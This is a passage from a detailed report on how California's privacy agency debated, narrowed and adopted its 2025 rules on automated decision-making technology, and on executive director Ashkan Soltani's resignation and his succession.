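Other groups cared more about getting protections in place. In *CPPA Votes to Advance Draft Regulations on ADMTs, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2024), EPIC supported the draft because people would learn when businesses used ADMT on them and could ask for information about the results. Becca Cramer-Mowder of ACLU California Action spoke about the coming change of president. She wanted strong protections for immigrants, transgender people, protesters and people seeking reproductive care, who could be targeted using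 consumer data, and asked the board to identify uses that should be banned altogether. Speakers from Consumer Reports, the UC Berkeley Labor Center, the California Labor Federation and the nurses' union also registered for the meeting.

Scherer's objection is hard to answer from the text. The agency could demand a company's full risk assessment at any time, but a company that had decided its software was not ADMT might not have written one. Mactaggart's exemption for human involvement would have made this problem worse, while the 2023 definition would have covered more of the everyday software he complained about. Le's preference for limiting the rules to high-stakes decisions seems the better compromise, because it would spare the barbershop without rewarding an employer that has a person approve whatever the software recommends.

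### Advertising to existing customers

The draft's definition of behavioral advertising included ads based on what people did on a business's own website or app. Advertising and business groups objected to this more than to almost anything else. They said the CCPA had been a compromise that let companies keep using their customers' data to advertise to those customers. The California Grocers Association gave the example of a family-owned business with four stores that had saved up for a rewards program. It said customers who opted out would lose coupons matched to their shopping.

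Shaikh pointed out that the draft gave people a choice about these ads, as they already have with marketing emails, and did not prohibit them. Laird added that the concern was businesses inferring things customers had never disclosed, and Le mentioned companies using such information to target people with loans or for-profit colleges. Urban argued that the statute's definition of profiling was broad enough to include a company's dealings with its own customers.

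Mactaggart went further than the trade groups and said people could opt out even of contextual ads, which match the page someone is viewing. That appears to be a mistake, because the draft excluded nonpersonalized advertising from its definition as long as the business did not build a profile or pass the information to a third party. He may again have been relying on the phrase "access to" and counting an ad for a bank as access to financial services.

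Le said he was responsive to the complaint that the rule broke an earlier agreement. He had heard much more support for rules on health care, housing and employment than for those on advertising or training data, so the rules on advertising and training data were the most likely to be dropped.

### The cost estimate

California requires an economic assessment of major regulations. Kelley Drye's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI* reported that the agency estimated costs of $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion in each later year, along with savings from reduced cybercrime. The estimate covered the whole package, including cybersecurity audits. Mactaggart put the cost of the risk assessment and automated decision-making rules at close to $2 billion.

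The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) hired two economists to review the assessment. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) rejected its conclusion that the savings would eventually far exceed the costs, and predicted a substantial net loss. In *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), CalChamber said the assessment had several problems, including that the agency had assumed pay rates that were too low for auditors and employees. The California Department of Finance (2024) had sent its own comments in September. According to Laird, it generally agreed with the method and only wanted more explanation of some effects on the wider economy.

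Both sides had reasons to present the numbers as they did, and the total is not very informative about ADMT. Savings from less cybercrime would presumably come mainly from the security audits, so they do little to justify rules on hiring software. The case for those rules depends on how much people gain from notices, explanations and fairer decisions, which is harder to measure in dollars. Urban thought the estimate was probably an upper limit, because the board seemed more likely to narrow the draft than expand it.

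### Whether the agency exceeded its mandate

CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency* argued that voters had given the agency only a narrow power over automated decision-making technology and none over artificial intelligence. Mactaggart similarly accused the board of trying to "backwards regulate AI". One comment to the agency argued that a human decision is not automated just because software informed it, so the agency could not legally regulate software that merely "facilitates" decisions.

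The agency clearly had to write some rules on automated decision-making technology, and even the Chamber accepted that the agency had a role. It was less clear how far those rules could go, because the law did not define the central term. The opt-out and access rights support the rules for hiring and lending software much more strongly than they support the opt-out from training. Urban could at least point to the law's broad definition of profiling to support the rules on first-party advertising.

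Several business groups wanted the legislature to settle these questions, especially since it was already considering bills on automated decisions. Liebert disagreed, saying that legislators deal with thousands of bills a year and could not give the subject the kind of attention the board was giving it.

### Why the board advanced a draft it expected to change

Worthe asked why business groups should expect changes in six months when the agency had not made them over the past year. Laird explained that the board had told staff in March to prepare the formal documents for that version of the text, so staff had listened to later comments without revising it, and Le said the draft "got frozen".

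Laird estimated that changing the draft before formal rulemaking would delay the rules by six to nine months, because the economists would have to revise their assessment and the Department of Finance would need another 60 to 90 days to review it. Once formal rulemaking began, the board could make any change it wanted, as long as it then held a 15-day comment period and updated a shorter economic form at the end. Urban reminded members that the agency had already faced a lawsuit for being late with these rules.

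Mactaggart was tired of hearing that the board would fix the draft later. He doubted that removing requirements from an existing economic model would take eight or nine months. He called the threat of lawsuits a red herring, because much narrower rules would also satisfy the law. Ronak Daylami of the Chamber worried that businesses would get only one real chance to influence the text. She said that in the previous rulemaking the agency had made changes after the first round of comments but no substantive ones after the second.

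Urban remembered the same rulemaking as evidence that the process worked, because she had been surprised by how substantial the first revision was. Liebert was willing to trust the process but did not rule out voting against the final rules. He told staff there were "major changes that need to be made".

Formal rulemaking began on 22 November 2024. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) announced a public hearing on 14 January 2025 and a 53-day comment period, longer than the required 45 days because Urban had asked for extra time over the holidays. Soltani's authority as director ended two days after the hearing. The draft still had its broad definition of a significant decision and its opt-outs for advertising and training, which the board cut back later in 2025.

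## The departure and what followed

Soltani announced his resignation at the board meeting of 8 November 2024, after the board had advanced the rules on automated decisions. He was attending remotely because of what he called "some health issues". Urban introduced the item as "an update regarding agency administration", according to the agency's published transcript. Soltani reviewed the agency's first three years, said it was "no longer a startup in state government", and told the board this was the right time for him to step down. He published almost the same words in a note that day.

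He had probably decided some weeks earlier. He told the board that he had hoped to give this update in October but that scheduling conflicts had prevented it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Rescheduled Board Meeting* (2024) moved the board's 4 October meeting to 8 November with two days' notice. The agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2024) for the October meeting had no item on agency administration. It listed a closed session on "Personnel Matters", but that may have had nothing to do with him.

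By 8 November, staff had a recruitment memo ready to hand out, and Le thanked Soltani for his thoughtfulness in developing a transition plan. Some of the board and senior staff therefore already knew he was leaving, so that day's vote on the rules cannot have prompted the resignation. The public had little warning, because the agenda, which the agency posts ten days before a meeting, described the item only as "agency administration".

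### The reasons he gave

All five board members praised Soltani. Le recalled a startup "with no printers", and Mactaggart remembered Soltani complaining about how many steps it took to get one. Urban praised the agency's relations with other regulators, including agreements with France's data protection authority that summer and with the US Federal Communications Commission the week before. Although Mactaggart had just cast the only vote against the ADMT rules, he told Soltani that his philosophy and expertise ran through "every single word" of the law they had worked on together.

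Soltani's published reason for leaving was that the agency's startup phase was over. Urban said the board had known from the beginning that others would take over the agency once it was ready.

He gave a more personal reason on 19 December, when the board passed a resolution in his honor and three state legislators presented another. He said he would love to continue but "desperately" needed to slow down, according to the agency's transcript. Mactaggart spoke of 16-hour days, seven days a week, for three years. Le said Soltani had probably put in more time than he should have.

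Exhaustion and the end of the startup phase are enough to explain why a founding director would leave after three years. Soltani mentioned his health only to explain why he was not in the room in November, so the remark is weak evidence about why he resigned.

The news surprised people outside the agency. Friel, de la Torre and Spencer Berthiaume wrote in *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* that the reasons "were not clear from what was shared during the meeting". Even de la Torre, who had left the agency's board earlier that year, either did not know more or chose not to say it. The article appeared on Privacy World, their law firm's blog, and advised readers to watch the choice of successor closely because a new director could change how aggressively the agency enforced the law.

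IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process* quoted Soltani's explanation and noted that there was no word on whether a replacement would be ready in time. Baker Botts' *California Privacy Protection Agency Updates* pointed to some uncertainty about the agency's direction and its "aggressive enforcement approach". None of these accounts reported a dispute with the board or outside pressure on Soltani to leave. Neither he nor the agency announced a next job.

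### Choosing a successor

Tiffany Garcia, the chief deputy, presented a hiring plan right after the tributes. The state would advertise the job for at least ten days. Human resources staff from outside the agency would score the applications, so that agency employees would not have to rank their own future boss. The board would review the results in closed session, interview the best candidates and choose one.

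Mactaggart called this the board's most important responsibility and asked to see the résumés and meet candidates in person. He also wanted the list of desirable qualifications to mention technology. He said Soltani could explain what was happening "behind the webpage" as well as how the law should apply to it. Mactaggart doubted that the board would find the same level of expertise, but he wanted candidates to know that it mattered.

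Urban agreed but pointed out that someone with other strengths could hire technical advisers. The draft list asked for "progressive experience" in leadership, meaning experience that had grown over time, and Mactaggart suggested using a word with fewer political connotations. The board approved the plan 5–0.

Garcia hoped to have scored applications ready for the December meeting. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2024) for 19 December listed a closed session on the appointment. At that meeting, the board voted 5–0 to make Garcia interim director from 17 January 2025 and to end Soltani's authority the day before, according to the agency's list of motions. The board did not announce a new director until March.

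That vote also shows how much the job had changed since 2021. Unlike Soltani's first delegation of authority that year, Garcia's had no end date, allowed her to hire the Chief Privacy Auditor, and would pass automatically to the next permanent director.

The board appointed Tom Kemp on 14 March, and he started on 1 April. Kemp had co-founded and run Centrify, a cybersecurity company, and had a degree in computer science and history, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. He had also advised on Proposition 24 and the Delete Act and written a book called *Containing Big Tech*. The board had found much of what Mactaggart wanted. Like Soltani, Kemp was a technologist who had worked on the laws he would administer, although his background was in running a company rather than in research and investigations.

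Enforcement did not slow down. *CPPA executive director offers window into agency's priorities*, Duball's mid-2025 interview with Kemp, reported that the agency's first two public CCPA settlements, with Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder, both concerned violations from 2023. The agency still had no audit division, and Kemp had just finished advertising for a chief auditor, a post that Proposition 24 had created almost five years earlier.

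### The retreat on automated decisions

The rules changed much more than the leadership did. The table shows who was running the agency at each stage.

| Date | Event | Executive director |
|---|---|---|
| From about spring 2024 | The Governor's office raises concerns with agency staff | Soltani |
| 8 November 2024 | Board advances the draft, 4–1 | Soltani |
| 19 February 2025 | Public comment period closes | Garcia (interim) |
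| 4 April 2025 | Board tells staff to narrow the draft | Kemp |
| 23 April 2025 | Governor Newsom writes to the board | Kemp |
| 1 May 2025 | Board approves the narrower text for comment, 5–0 | Kemp |
| 24 July 2025 | Board adopts the final rules, 5–0 | Kemp |

During the comment period, business groups repeated their objections to the draft. Members of the California Legislature (2025) also objected, writing that the agency "must avoid operating in a vacuum" and citing the agency's own estimates of $3.5 billion in first-year costs and 98,000 initial job losses.

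The board made its main retreat at the April meeting. It narrowed key definitions and removed the limits on using personal data for targeted advertising and AI training, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Mactaggart warned that if the board passed the existing draft, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". He complained that the board had argued for nearly two years without making much progress on his concerns, according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*, but it did make progress on them at this meeting.

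Newsom's letter came almost three weeks later. Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules* called it an unusual move. Newsom wrote that the rules could have unintended consequences and impose substantial costs, and that the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". According to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, he added that his office had been telling agency staff about the problem "over the last year". Kemp replied that the board and staff were still refining the draft and thanked the Governor's office for its "continued engagement".

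Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, told KQED that the letter contained a lot of industry talking points and that the agency had broad authority to write such rules. About a week before the letter, nearly 30 unions and digital rights and privacy groups had written to urge the agency to keep going.

On 1 May the board approved the narrower text. *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway*, which LAist republished from CalMatters, reported three main changes: the ADMT rules no longer covered behavioral advertising, regulated a narrower range of automated decisions, and no longer used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The $834 million presumably covers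 only part of the package, since the estimate for the whole was $3.5 billion.

Consumer groups were unhappy, and EPIC (2025) blamed "immense pressure" from the technology industry, some state lawmakers and Newsom. Brandie Nonnecke, who had joined the board since December, worried that companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded" if the agency relied on industry to show what a risk assessment should look like. The text still passed unanimously.

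Kemp described the changes differently. He told Duball that the board wanted its risk assessments to fit better with the EU's data protection law and Colorado's AI law, so that a business could reuse work it had done elsewhere. He also rejected the argument that the agency should leave the subject to the legislature, because Proposition 24 required it to write these rules.

### The final rules

The board made no further significant changes before adopting the package on 24 July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) reported complaints from industry groups, which still wanted less regulation, and from consumer and labor groups, which wanted more.

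The most important change was to the definition of ADMT. The November 2024 draft had covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The new definition covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, as Mondaq's *California regulator releases updated draft regulations* explained. Under the final text, software substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

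- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

An employer can therefore score job applicants with software and stay outside the ADMT rules, as long as its recruiters actually look at the applications and can overrule the score. This is close to the human-involvement exemption Mactaggart had asked for in November.

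Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, worried that a company could claim a human was in control when that person was only "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day". The three conditions prohibit this, since signing off is not reviewing, but the company is the first to decide whether it meets them. Labor groups had the same complaint about the earlier draft, and the narrower definition makes the problem worse.

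The rules still apply to decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. They no longer cover insurance, criminal justice or essential goods, so Mactaggart's worry about grocery deliveries no longer applies. They also omit the proposed right to opt out of having one's data used for training. The rules still cover some advertising, because a business that sells personal information, or shares it for advertising across different companies' sites, has to do a risk assessment.

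The Office of Administrative Law approved the package in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on notices, opt-outs and access. They must send the agency their first risk assessment information by 1 April 2028, and the largest companies' first cybersecurity audit reports are due the same day.

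The agency's list of motions up to 1 May 2026 contains no vote to change or delay these rules. On that schedule, the ADMT requirements were a few weeks away in early December 2026, more than six years after voters asked for them.

### Whether his departure weakened the rules

CalMatters reported that the agency revisited the rules after losing two leaders "seen as pro-consumer", Soltani and Le. It did not say their departures caused the changes, though a reader could easily infer that they did.

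It is reasonable to argue that Soltani's departure led to deeper cuts in the draft rules. The director supervises the staff who analyze public comments and draft revisions, and in May the board mostly adopted what staff had proposed in writing. A director who wanted strong rules could have offered the board smaller cuts. The Governor's office had been complaining to staff since about spring 2024, yet the draft stayed broad until Soltani left.

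But the draft would probably have stayed broad during those months under any director, because the board had put off its changes until after the formal comment period. That period ended on 19 February 2025, a month after Soltani left.

Board members also had doubts about the draft before Soltani left. Even Le, Liebert and Urban, who voted for it in November 2024, had wanted or expected changes. The board first removed the rules on advertising and training data, which Le had already found had less support than the rest.

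The agency's philosophy does not appear to have changed with its director either. Kemp had been in the job for four days when the board met on 4 April, so staff probably prepared for that meeting under Garcia, who credited Soltani with bringing her to the agency. Kemp had also written *Containing Big Tech*, so a board looking for a friendlier regulator would have been unlikely to choose him.

Le's exit is a more plausible cause, since he had led the drafting and had a vote. But the other three members who had supported the draft in November voted for the narrower version. It would still have passed 4–1 if Le had stayed and opposed it. He might have persuaded a colleague or two to keep a broader definition of ADMT, which would have mattered more than his vote.

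The outside pressure did not depend on either man. Soltani said at a meeting in 2024 that businesses and their representatives wrote 90 percent of the early comments on the draft. By April 2025 the board also faced pressure from legislators, threats of lawsuits and a November deadline for finishing the rules, and the Governor's letter was still to come. Soltani might not have resisted, given Mactaggart's recollection of his views on regulating technology. His departure may have affected some details, but the board would very likely have narrowed the rules even if he had stayed.

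### Soltani's work since leaving

Soltani told the board in November 2024 that he expected to stay active in privacy and that, depending on the rules, members might hear from him "whether you like it or not". His profile at EPIC describes him as an independent researcher and technologist who works as a consultant and expert on "multiple state and federal privacy matters", but does not name the cases or clients.

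EPIC opposed the 2025 changes to the rules. Neither its profile of Soltani nor the CalMatters article about the agency's retreat includes his opinion of the changes. The CalMatters article includes a picture of him and mentions his departure, but the only remark it reports from him is the one about business comments, which he made while still director.
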